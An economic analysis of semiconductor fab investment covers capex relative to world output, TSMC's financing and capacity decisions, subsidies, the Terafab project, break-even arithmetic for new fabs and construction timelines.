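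The rise since the 2010s is still large and has lasted longer than a normal upswing. The share in 2026 is nearly three times the average for 2008 to 2017. Total capex has followed a similar path. It was $113.1 billion in 2020, or 0.13 percent of world output. For 2021, Shilov reports an estimate of $152 billion by the research firm IC Insights, or 0.15 percent. The estimate for 2026 is 0.19 to 0.23 percent.

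AI explains only part of this. In 2021, chipmakers raised their capex by 34 percent in response to the pandemic chip shortage. China's spending on fab equipment then rose to a peak of $50 billion in 2024, more than 40 percent of the world's equipment sales. Chinese chipmakers had no EUV machines, so they used most of that equipment for older generations of chips. In March 2025, SEMI expected Chinese spending to fall by 24 percent that year. World equipment sales still rose by 15 percent in 2025, to $135 billion, and are set to rise by another 35 percent in 2026, mainly because of AI.

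Memory spending has shifted from flash to DRAM, which is further evidence of AI's effect. In 2021 chipmakers spent $27.9 billion on capacity for flash, the type of memory used for storage, and $24 billion on DRAM. In the SEMI (2026) forecast from July, DRAM equipment was worth $38.8 billion, nearly three times the $13.9 billion for flash equipment. SEMI attributes much of the DRAM spending to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in AI chips. The December forecast raised the DRAM figure to $46.1 billion.

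Chip sales have grown faster than world output, and by 2025, unlike equipment sales, they were higher relative to output than in 2000. From 2020 to 2025 they rose by 80 percent, while world output rose by 37 percent in dollars. In late 2021 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive of the investment fund Mubadala, predicted that annual chip sales would take eight to ten years to double from half a trillion dollars, but more than half of that increase came in the first four years.

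Equipment sales equaled 23 percent of chip sales in 2000, an average of 12 percent from 2008 to 2017, and 17 percent in 2025. By this measure, the industry is investing less heavily than it did just before the 2001 crash. This is only limited reassurance against another glut, because high chip prices raise sales without requiring more equipment. Nvidia's revenue, for example, counts as chip sales, and a large part of it is profit. If chip prices fell, the same equipment spending would equal a much larger share of chip sales.

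### Other investment booms

As a share of world output, British railway investment at its 1847 peak was perhaps two to three times as large as the chip industry's 0.2 percent in 2026. Railway investment peaked at about 7 percent of Britain's national output, but Britain produced well under a tenth of the world's output at the time. Comparisons with past booms often mix shares of national and world output, which in this case would make the railway boom look 35 times as large as chip investment.

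The next table gives both measures where they make sense. The historical figures are rounded, and the world shares before 2000 are rough because estimates of world output are less reliable for those years.

| Investment | Year | Share of national output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | about 7% | perhaps 0.5% |
| Apollo program | 1966 | 0.4% | 0.14% |
| US telecommunications | 2000 | 1.2% | 0.35% |
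| All energy investment | 2025 | – | 2.8% |
| All chip-industry capex | 2026 | – | 0.19–0.23% |
| Capex of four hyperscalers | 2026 | 2.2% | 0.58% |

The Apollo program cost about $3 billion in 1966, when American output was $815 billion and world output a little over $2 trillion. NASA's total spending was about twice that. The chip industry invests a somewhat larger share of world output than the United States spent on Apollo that year. The comparison is loose because most of Apollo's money paid for salaries, development work and rockets that flew once, and little of it was capex in the usual sense.

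Telecommunications investment is a closer match. American phone and cable companies invested about $120 billion in 2000, much of it in fiber-optic networks that went largely unused for years. That was about one and a half times the share of world output that chipmakers worldwide will invest in 2026.

Energy investment is much larger. The International Energy Agency estimated it at $3.3 trillion for 2025, including oil wells, power plants, grids and better insulation. Solar power alone received about $450 billion, or 0.38 percent of world output, nearly twice the chip industry's share in 2026. The world already invests this much every year in a single manufactured technology, although solar panels are far easier to make than leading-edge chips and many more companies can produce them.

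The hyperscalers' 2.2 percent of American output is not directly comparable with the 1.2 percent for telecommunications, because it includes spending on data centers in other countries. It is based on American output of $32.64 trillion, as reported by Voronoi. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If half of the hyperscalers' spending is also in the United States, that half equals about 1.1 percent of American output, close to the telecommunications peak.

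Much of the money spent in the United States also goes to foreign suppliers. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy found that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 62 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. But this investment added much less to American GDP growth than those rates suggest, because companies import so much of the hardware.

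The assets also last for different lengths of time. Trains still run on many of the lines Britain built in the 1840s, cloud companies have to replace their servers about every six years, and fabs fall somewhere in between.

### What a small share means

Worldwide, capex is a true share of output because gross world product equals all spending on final goods and services, and a lithography machine or a cleanroom is a final good. One country's imports are another's exports, so they cancel out. Chip sales can be compared with world output but are not a part of it, because most chips go into phones, cars and servers whose prices already include them.

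The share helps show whether the world has the resources for more fabs. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output each year, or more than $30 trillion, and the chip industry accounts for less than 1 percent of that investment. Doubling the industry's capital spending would take another 0.2 percent of world output. The world economy grows by that much in about four weeks at the 2.6 percent annual rate that the IMF projected for 2026 at market exchange rates. A shortage of total world output therefore does not limit fab construction.

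A country cannot freely shift output from one use to another. Building fewer apartment blocks frees concrete and electricians, some of whom could work on a fab, but it doesn't free anyone who can polish a mirror for an EUV machine. Savings are also hard to redirect, because pension funds and households have already committed most of theirs to housing, government debt and existing companies, and someone has to persuade them that a new fab is a better investment.

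If the supply of chipmaking machines cannot grow quickly, extra spending raises their price, and fab investment still rises as a share of world output. If chipmakers spent 20 percent more on tools in a year when toolmakers raised prices by 20 percent, tool spending as a share of world output would rise by about a fifth, but fabs would get no more tools than before. Some of the growth since 2023 has probably come from higher prices, since strong demand has made it easier for toolmakers such as ASML to raise them.

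The small share also understates how much the world depends on chips. It reflects what buyers pay for fabs and tools, but they would pay far more rather than go without. World output would fall by much more than 0.2 percent if every fab closed, because car factories, phone networks and banks all need chips.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Fab investment is more concentrated than world ratios show. The table shows SEMI's regional forecasts for 2026 as a share of each place's output. The American and Chinese output figures come from Voronoi, and the figures for Taiwan and South Korea are rounded.

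| Place | Fab equipment, 2026 forecast | Output, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $24.5 billion | about $1 trillion | 2.5% |
| South Korea | $27 billion | about $1.9 trillion | 1.4% |
| China | $36 billion | $21.55 trillion | 0.17% |
| United States (equipment for all of the Americas) | $20 billion | $32.64 trillion | 0.06% |
| World | $130 billion | $126.3 trillion | 0.10% |

Taiwan's share is about 25 times the world's, and South Korea's is about 14 times. SEMI later forecast similar amounts, according to eeNews Europe. It expected South Korea to spend $86 billion and Taiwan $75 billion on 300-millimeter fab equipment from 2026 to 2028, an average of about $29 billion and $25 billion a year.

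Actual spending is probably higher in both Taiwan and South Korea. Raising Taiwan's figure in line with the world total gives about $30 billion, or 3 percent of its output. Buildings and other costs would bring this to between 4 and 5 percent. TSMC's whole 2026 budget equals about 6 percent of Taiwan's output, although the company spends part of it in Arizona, Japan and Germany. South Korea's figure may need a larger correction, because its chipmakers specialize in memory. SEMI's forecast for DRAM equipment in 2026 rose from $25 billion in March 2025 to $46.1 billion in December 2026. If South Korean spending has grown in the same proportion, it is close to $50 billion, or 2.6 percent of the country's output.

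These shares overstate how much of each economy's own labor and materials the fabs use. Taiwan imports most of its advanced tools, including every EUV machine, so much of the money goes to Dutch, American and Japanese companies. Construction, installation and the training of engineers have to happen locally, and a few companies compete for the same workers.

Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the income. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF found in October that the strongest economies combined low exposure to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East with close ties to the AI hardware supply chain. Taiwan's economy grew by 8.7 percent in 2025, more than four times the average for advanced economies. This can change quickly. Taiwan's output in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 12.4 percent higher than a year earlier, but the IMF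 forecast in April that it would fall by 0.8 percent by the fourth quarter of 2026.

If equipment spending fell by 40 percent, as it did in 2001, the direct loss of investment would be less than 0.06 percent of world output. In Taiwan, the loss would be 1 percent or more of Taiwan's output. Lower imports of tools would offset much of that loss, but Taiwan's chip exports would probably be falling at the same time.

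## Who pays for fabs and how chipmakers decide how much to build

TSMC pays for most of its new fabs with profits from its existing ones. Chipmakers with weaker profits depend on lenders, shareholders, customers or governments for money. Whoever supplies the money bears part of the loss if a fab runs far below capacity.

### How TSMC pays for its fabs

TSMC's operations brought in TWD2.3 trillion of cash in 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company spent TWD1.3 trillion ($40.9 billion) on capex and TWD467 billion on dividends, and saved most of the rest. The pattern continued in 2026, according to figures that TSMC gave in July and 张 reported in October.

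| TWD billion | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 783 | 920 | 1,703 |
| Capex | 496 | 443 | 939 |
| Left after capex | 287 | 477 | 764 |
| Dividends | 156 | 156 | 312 |
| Left after dividends | 131 | 321 | 452 |

TSMC spent 55 percent of its cash from operations on capex. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion at the end of September 2026, enough to pay for two years of capex at the 2026 level. The company also issues bonds and borrows from banks, but could manage without either.

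TSMC's capex will be about 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, and its revenue is growing almost as fast. Its capital intensity (capex as a share of revenue) was 34 percent in 2025 and will be about 35 percent in 2026, with revenue growth of 44 percent and capex of $62 billion.

At its third-quarter pace, TSMC has about $40 billion a year left after capex and dividends. It could therefore raise its capex to about $100 billion without borrowing or using its savings. Analysts expect a smaller increase. 张 reports 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

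TSMC shares the cost of some foreign fabs with customers. Sony, Denso and Toyota own minority stakes in its Japanese subsidiary, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10 percent of the German one. These companies mainly want older generations of chips for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. A customer that owns part of a fab shares the loss when the fab is underused and has a reason to keep ordering from it.

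### Chipmakers that need outside money

Other chipmakers have less cash to spare. The table uses each company's own accounts, except that the 2026 figures for TSMC are forecasts.

| Company | Year | Revenue | Capex | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2026 | $176 billion | $62 billion | 35% |
| Micron | fiscal 2025 | $37.4 billion | $13.8 billion | 37% |
| Intel | 2024 | $53.1 billion | $23.9 billion | 45% |
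| SMIC (China) | 2024 | $8.0 billion | $7.3 billion | 91% |

Micron's operations brought in $17.5 billion that year, enough to pay for its capex, which it reports after subtracting government contributions. Memory makers cannot always fund their capex from operations. When memory prices collapsed in 2023, SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion). It cut its investment by more than half and raised $1.7 billion from bonds that holders could exchange for shares. In 2025 it made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won. By July 2026 memory was so profitable that Wei told investors he was jealous of one memory company's 86 percent gross margin.

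Memory makers rely on profits to fund expansion, so their investment follows prices. When prices are high, they all have money to expand, and their new capacity arrives at the same time. After prices crash, they have little money to build for the next shortage.

Intel's operations generated only $8.3 billion in cash in 2024, about a third of its capital spending. It had already turned to investment firms to help fund its fabs. In 2022 Brookfield agreed to pay 49 percent of the cost of two Arizona fabs, a project of up to $30 billion, and in 2024 Apollo paid $11 billion for 49 percent of a venture that owned rights to an Irish fab's output. Such partners expect a share of the income for years, so their money costs Intel more than using its own profits would. In 2025 Intel sold shares to SoftBank for $2 billion, to Nvidia for $5 billion, and to the US government.

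Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips, had no chip sales to reinvest. Its eight original corporate shareholders invested ¥7.3 billion (about $50 million). By spring 2025 the Japanese government had approved ¥1.72 trillion in support, more than 200 times as much. Rapidus has estimated that it needs about ¥5 trillion to reach volume production.

SMIC could not spend 91 percent of its revenue on capex without outside investors, notably the Chinese state. The state invests mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. The fund's third phase, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The state accepts lower returns than private investors would because it wants a domestic supply of chips. As a result, Chinese chipmakers can keep building fabs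 when profits are poor, which adds to the glut of older chips.

### Subsidies promised and subsidies paid

Companies have received much less than governments have announced, because governments usually pay in stages as a project advances. TSMC's accounts show subsidies of TWD47.5 billion in 2023 and TWD75.2 billion in 2024 from the United States, Japan, Germany and China. The total was about $3.9 billion, or 6 percent of the company's capital spending in those two years.

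| Support | Amount promised or approved | Money paid |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act, Intel | $7.9 billion in grants, later replaced by a share purchase | $7.9 billion by August 2025, including $5.7 billion for shares |
| US CHIPS Act, TSMC | up to $6.6 billion in grants | $1.5 billion by the end of 2024 |
| Japan, TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs | up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) | paid in stages |
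| Germany, TSMC's Dresden fab | €5 billion | paid in stages |
| Germany, Intel's Magdeburg fabs | €9.9 billion | nothing for the fabs, which Intel canceled in 2025 |

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. Besides Intel and TSMC, the largest awards went to Micron, with more than $6 billion, and Samsung, with $4.7 billion. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using the unpaid part of Intel's grants and money from a separate defense program. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants. The deal did not increase the total the government had promised Intel, but taxpayers now own shares that can gain or lose value.

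For a company building today, the American tax credit is worth more than the grants. It originally covered 25 percent of qualifying investment. A 2025 law raised it to 35 percent for property that enters service from 2026 onward, if construction begins by the end of 2026. If all of a $25 billion plant qualified, the credit would be $8.75 billion, more than TSMC's whole grant for three fabs. The deadline gives companies a reason to start work early, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab less than four weeks before that deadline.

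South Korea also relies mainly on tax relief and cheap credit. Since 2025, large companies have been able to subtract 20 percent of what they invest in chip facilities from their taxes. The government's 33 trillion won (about $23 billion) support package for the industry consists largely of loans. The EU's own Chips Act set a target of €43 billion in public and private money, but only €3.3 billion was to come from the EU budget. National governments pay for most of the subsidies, after the European Commission approves them.

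Under the January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and TSMC's Arizona projects probably account for most of it. Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees, which cost it nothing unless borrowers default. Neither pledge is a subsidy, though the guarantees can help smaller suppliers follow TSMC abroad. TSMC itself hardly needs them. Companies that build American fabs also get exemptions from chip tariffs, in proportion to the capacity they build.

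### Terafab

Terafab, the Texas chip complex planned by Elon Musk's companies, is an attempt by large buyers of chips to build their own fabs. Its announced cost rose from roughly $20 billion in March 2026 to $25 billion in April, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. In May, SpaceX applied for tax relief on a project that would cost $55 billion in its initial phases and up to $119 billion in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas*.

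In August, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion, or 31 percent of the $55 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* says that this phase will probably use 14A, a future Intel process, and that the campus will make, package and test both logic and memory chips.

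Texas's support for Terafab is small so far, a $30 million grant that covers about 0.2 percent of the first phase. County commissioners voted 4–1 in June to exempt the project from county property tax for 35 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures 100% property tax exemption*. In return, SpaceX will pay $10 million at the start and then $20 million a year, The American Bazaar reports. The federal tax credit could be worth far more, $5.9 billion if the whole first phase qualified.

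Construction is at an early stage. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* reported in November that work had begun in April on a smaller site at Tesla's Austin campus for testing chip designs. Volume production is planned for Grimes County. Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, described poured concrete foundations and a growing cleared area at the Texas project in September.

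The $119 billion budget is far too small for the stated goal of a terawatt of computing a year. Fabs to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year, including memory and packaging, cost about $6 billion, or up to $14 billion at recent American prices. At those prices, the budget would buy capacity for 8 to 20 gigawatts a year, at most 2 percent of the goal. Capacity for a terawatt a year would cost $6 trillion to $14 trillion. The financial commitment behind the project is also vague. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes only a "general framework" with Tesla.

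### When a new fab is worth building

A fab can earn money for a decade or more, but its owner has to pay for it before knowing how strong demand will be. A simplified example shows how likely lasting demand must be for building to make sense.

A hypothetical fab costs $30 billion and can process 30,000 wafers a month, or 360,000 a year. Its cost of $1 million per monthly wafer start is within the range for a 2 nm fab in the United States. It sells wafers for $30,000 each. Its running costs are $1.5 billion a year plus $5,000 for each wafer it makes, and it depreciates the $30 billion over five years.

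| Yearly result | 90% utilization | 60% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 324,000 | 216,000 |
| Revenue | $9.7 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Running costs | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Cash earned | $6.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Depreciation | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Profit or loss | +$0.6 billion | –$2.1 billion |

The fab makes money at 90 percent utilization and loses money at 60 percent. Counting only these five years, the chance of strong demand would have to be at least 78 percent to justify building, because the possible loss is 3.5 times the possible profit.

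The odds look better over the fab's whole life, since depreciation ends after five years and the cash keeps coming. Assume that the fab runs for ten years and that investors require a return of 10 percent a year. Ten yearly payments are then worth 6.14 times one payment today. The cash is worth $40.6 billion if demand lasts and $24.0 billion if it does not, so the fab gains $10.6 billion or loses $6.0 billion after its cost. Building breaks even when the chance of strong demand is:

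loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 6.0 ÷ 16.6 = 36 percent

The fab could recover its cost even if demand weakened partway through the decade. Three years at 90 percent utilization followed by seven at 60 percent would be worth $30.7 billion, slightly more than the fab costs.

This calculation is still too favorable because wafer prices usually fall when fabs are half empty, and chipmakers spend much of the money well before they can sell anything. The next table adds a 20 percent fall in wafer prices when demand is weak, then assumes the company spends the $30 billion two years before production begins. At a 10 percent annual return, that delay raises the effective cost to $36.3 billion.

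| Assumption | Gain if demand lasts | Loss if it does not | Break-even chance of lasting demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 36% |
| Prices fall 20% in a slump | $10.6 billion | $14.0 billion | 57% |
| Money spent two years early | $4.3 billion | $12.3 billion | 74% |
| Both | $4.3 billion | $20.3 billion | 83% |
| Both, with a 35% tax credit when production begins | $14.8 billion | $9.8 billion | 40% |

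Modest changes in the assumptions move the break-even point from about one in three to more than four in five. The tax credit lowers the higher figure to 40 percent, which helps explain why companies consider such support essential for American fabs. A lower construction cost has a similar effect. If the same fab cost $20 billion in Taiwan, the break-even chance with both problems and no credit would be 33 percent.

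TSMC also faces a cost that a new competitor would not, because its extra capacity could lower the prices it gets for wafers from all its other fabs. TSMC's revenue in 2026 will be about $176 billion, so a 1 percent price drop would cost it $1.8 billion a year. Over ten years, the present value of that loss is $10.8 billion, slightly more than the fab gains in the basic case. A dominant chipmaker can therefore lose money on a fab that would be profitable for a rival. The effect is weaker during a shortage, when TSMC could sell more wafers without cutting its prices.

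### The charge that TSMC built too little

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026 that TSMC had caused the AI chip shortage by investing too little. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors that demand for computing exceeded what they could supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that their constraint was chips from TSMC, since they had arranged their power supplies years in advance.

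Thompson points out that TSMC's capex fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a surge in spending by the hyperscalers. Based on TSMC's own totals, its capex averaged about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then was about $30 billion in each of the next two years.

Thompson considers building cautiously rational for a foundry (a company that makes chips for others), given the cost of idle fabs. But it leaves TSMC's customers with the risk of losing sales if they cannot get enough chips. Those lost sales do not appear in anyone's accounts, but Thompson thinks they could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Thompson argues that asking TSMC to build more will not help, because it has already decided not to risk idle fabs, and that only the fear of losing orders to Intel or Samsung would persuade it to.

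*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 post by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and a coauthor, makes a related argument. It describes a "fab capex overhang," meaning that buyers already spend so much on AI hardware that the cost of the fabs that make its chips looks small. Nvidia's 2025 earnings of about $100 billion could have paid for the previous three years of TSMC's capex. The post also estimates that Nvidia used about 20 percent of TSMC's capacity, or $6 billion of its yearly depreciation, to earn $200 billion in revenue.

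The comparison with Nvidia's revenue has the same weakness as the trillion-dollar claim about fabs, but it shows why TSMC has less reason to expand than its customers would like. The post puts TSMC's 2025 AI revenue at around $30 billion, or 15 cents per dollar of Nvidia's revenue. TSMC's own figure for AI processors, a high-teens percentage of its $122 billion revenue, suggests slightly over $20 billion. Most of the value of an extra wafer therefore goes to other companies, while TSMC pays for the fab.

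The flat years probably had a large but not decisive effect on today's supply. If TSMC had spent $40 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, about as much as it spent in 2025, the extra $20 billion would have bought logic and packaging capacity for roughly 6 to 8 gigawatts of AI chips a year, at $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion per gigawatt. That is 20 to 28 percent of the 30 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expected for 2026. Making those chips would also have required memory makers to expand.

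TSMC also had good reason to be cautious at the time. Its revenue fell by about 9 percent in 2023 as sales of phones and PCs slumped, and Nvidia accounted for only 11 to 12 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and 2024. Capacity still grew while capex was flat, since even a constant budget adds new fabs each year. TSMC's revenue will nearly double between 2024 and 2026, mostly using fabs and tools it bought earlier, though higher prices explain part of the increase.

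### TSMC's reply and its larger budgets

When an analyst asked in January 2026 about the risk of an AI bubble, Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion. "If we did not do it carefully, that will be a big disaster," he told investors. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was improving their businesses, and he also checked their finances.

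TSMC makes its own estimate of demand rather than simply adding up its customers' forecasts. In July, Wei said he believed that each customer was telling the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Chip designers compete for many of the same buyers, so if several each plan to win a large market share, their combined orders can exceed any plausible demand. TSMC also checks the progress of data center sites, including their racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October, it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States.

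These checks can show that buyers have money and places to put the chips in the next year or two, but they are much weaker evidence about demand in 2029 or 2030, when fabs that TSMC starts now will be producing. In January, Wei said he did not know whether the industry could have several good years in a row.

TSMC still raised its budget in July to between $60 billion and $64 billion, up from the nearly $56 billion it had expected to spend in April. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason and more expensive tools as the second, so part of the increase does not add capacity. Morningstar interpreted the change as a response to hyperscalers' higher budgets for 2027. In October, TSMC kept the range and said it would spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

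The increase partly addresses Thompson's criticism. TSMC's capex will have slightly more than doubled, from $29.8 billion in 2024 to about $62 billion in 2026, while capex at the four largest hyperscalers will have nearly tripled. In July, Wei still described the gap between demand and supply as very big, and he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

A few unused fabs would do little damage to TSMC's profits. If it built $20 billion of capacity that went unused, depreciation over five years would be $4 billion a year, or 2.3 percent of its 2026 revenue. Its gross margin would fall from about 66 percent to 64 percent, still well above its long-term target of at least 56 percent. The disaster Wei described would require a general slump that also left existing fabs idle. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter of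 2026. If those sales fell by half, TSMC would lose about a third of its revenue while depreciation on several years of record investment continued.

TSMC has also chosen not to charge as much as the shortage would allow. Wei told investors that the company would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. Huang said in January that price increases in recent years had only covered the rising costs of tools, materials and labor. Holding prices down helps TSMC keep its customers' trust, but it also leaves most of the extra profit from scarce chips with them, which reduces TSMC's reward for building more capacity.

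### Moving the risk to buyers

Buyers who want more capacity than a chipmaker would build on its own can take over some of the risk. The simplest way is to pay more for wafers. In a 2025 post, Patel suggests this approach for other data center suppliers, such as gas turbine makers, which hyperscalers could pay enough to earn very high profits for a few years. In the least favorable case above, with early spending and falling prices, a 20 percent higher wafer price during strong demand would lower the chance of strong demand needed to break even from 83 to 56 percent. But the chipmaker would still bear the whole loss in a slump, when nobody pays the higher price.

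A take-or-pay contract protects the chipmaker in a slump because the customer must pay for a fixed number of wafers even if it no longer wants them. Suppose customers in the example commit to buying enough wafers to raise utilization from 60 to 90 percent, at $30,000 a wafer for five years. If demand fails, those payments are worth $12.3 billion and cut the loss from $20.3 billion to $8.0 billion. The chance of strong demand needed to break even falls to 65 percent.

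The $12.3 billion guarantee would be small compared with what the buyers would spend on equipping data centers. At 3 nm wafer counts and 90 percent utilization, the fab's yearly output would fill about 6 gigawatts of data centers, which would cost roughly $200 billion to $300 billion to equip. The guarantee is 4 to 6 percent of that, and the buyers would pay it only if demand failed.

With a prepayment, the customer pays cash before the fab delivers wafers and usually gets it back as a discount on later purchases. The chipmaker needs less outside financing and doesn't have to collect the money later from a customer in financial trouble. TSMC and other foundries accepted billions of dollars this way during the pandemic chip shortage. How well a prepayment protects the chipmaker depends on the terms, since a refundable deposit provides a cheap loan but no protection if the customer backs out.

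A promise to buy is less secure than cash, because AI companies are most likely to run out of money when demand for AI chips collapses. A guarantee from a hyperscaler with other profitable businesses is therefore worth more than one from an AI startup. Even solvent customers may try to renegotiate in a slump, and a chipmaker that wants their next order may agree.

Long-term contracts can also help a weaker foundry compete. In July 2025 Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla through 2033, which gave its Texas fab a major customer. Terafab's planned use of Intel's 14A process could also give Intel one. Thompson thinks hyperscalers should support weaker foundries even at considerable cost, because they will otherwise lose far more in sales.

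Switching takes years, however, and the customer risks worse chips or delays. Wei said in July that a customer needs about five years to learn a new process, design and test a chip for it, and reach volume production. An order placed with Intel or Samsung in 2026 will therefore add little to supply before about 2030, but the threat of losing such orders can affect TSMC's plans much sooner. Wei told investors in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others.

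Packaging is easier to divide between companies. TSMC was so short of packaging capacity in July that Wei welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel. If Intel packages some of the processors, TSMC can sell more wafers without building as many packaging plants, and Intel bears the risk that its own plants will stand empty.

Terafab would shift the most risk to buyers, because they would pay for the fab themselves. In October 2026 Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing the use of Terafab capacity. Several arrangements were possible, but TSMC would insist on running the factory. If Musk's companies owned a fab that TSMC operated, they would bear the depreciation whether or not they needed the chips, and TSMC could expand without risking much of its own money. TSMC would have difficulty finding enough experienced engineers to run the fab alongside the nearly 20 it was already building.

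## How quickly money becomes chip capacity

A chipmaker that decides in December 2026 to build a leading-edge fab can expect full output between mid-2029 and early 2032, depending mainly on the country. Until then, extra chips have to come from fabs already under construction, from converted older lines, or from wafers that would otherwise go into phones and PCs.

### From decision to full output

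Design and permits come first. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) notes that many of the specialized chemicals and gases a fab uses need their own permits, which can delay or halt operations. Contractors then build the shell and cleanroom, and toolmakers deliver and connect the machines. During qualification, engineers run test wafers until each tool, and then the whole process, makes chips that meet the specification. The last stage is the ramp, when the company adds the remaining tools and raises the yield until the fab reaches its planned output.

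TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan in January 2018 and began making 5 nm chips there in volume in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024.

| Stage | Fab 18, Taiwan | First Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking to first tools | about 13 months | about 20 months |
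| First tools to volume production | about 14 months | about 23 months |
| Total | about 27 months | about 43 months |

Slow construction explains less than half of the 16-month difference. The rest came after the first tools arrived, when TSMC could not find enough workers in Arizona who knew how to install them.

When volume production begins, output is still far below its full level. Wei told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to SemiWiki. TSMC's 2 nm process began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, but it contributed only 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. TSMC expected the 2 nm ramp to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, since new fabs have high costs while they make few wafers.

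Yields improve slowly because each experiment takes so long. A leading-edge wafer goes through some 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and typically spends about three months in the fab. Engineers who change an early step may wait most of that time to learn whether the chips work. TSMC is increasing 2 nm production in several fabs at once, which may speed up learning because each fab produces its own data on defects. It also uses AI to compare machine settings, and says this has cut the time needed to validate new tools and reach volume production by more than 20 percent.

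Packaging and assembly add a further delay. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the logic chips about 16 weeks before the finished AI processor ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipment.

TechSpot reports that Exyte, a fab construction firm, puts the time from permits and design to the first production wafers at about 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. Its figure for Taiwan, about 20 months, comes from one very large fab and may be unusually low. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders not working around the clock. Adding one to two years to ramp up production brings the total to 2.7 to 3.7 years in Taiwan and 4.2 to 5.2 years in the United States.

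These times apply to a process that already works. TSMC says a new one, such as A14, the successor to 2 nm, takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and ramp up. Money that chipmakers commit in 2026 can therefore buy more 3 nm and 2 nm capacity this decade, but it can do little to make a process available sooner if nobody has started to develop it.

### Construction times since 1990

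The best long-run evidence covers about 635 fabs that companies built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production and found an average of 682 days.

| Region | Average days | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 1.6 |
| South Korea | 620 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 1.8 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 1.9 |
| China | 701 | 1.9 |
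| Americas | 736 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 2.1 |

Fab projects in the United States have slowed steadily, which the country's overall average does not show. They took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. China built 95 fabs in the 2010s, and its average fell to 675 days from 747 the decade before. China's greater practice at building fabs probably explains part of this difference, as does regulation. Size does not seem to matter much, since fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 to 731 days on average, depending on the region.

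VerWey's figures leave out permits and the ramp. They also exclude expansions of existing sites, which is how TSMC and Samsung often add capacity.

Recent leading-edge fabs have taken longer. Fab 18 took about 820 days, compared with an average of 642 for Taiwanese fabs in the 2010s, and the first Arizona fab took about 1,300. TSMC had begun its second Arizona fab by December 2022 and expects production in the third quarter of 2027, more than four and a half years later.

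Some of this time reflects business decisions rather than technical limits. TrendForce reported that Intel's Ohio site had been delayed from 2025 to the end of 2026, and that Samsung's Texas fab, which had not yet received a subsidy, was also delayed. In early 2025 Intel postponed Ohio again, to 2030 or 2031, to match its spending to demand. TSMC changed its plan for its second Japanese fab from 7 nm-class chips to 3 nm, and now expects production in 2028.

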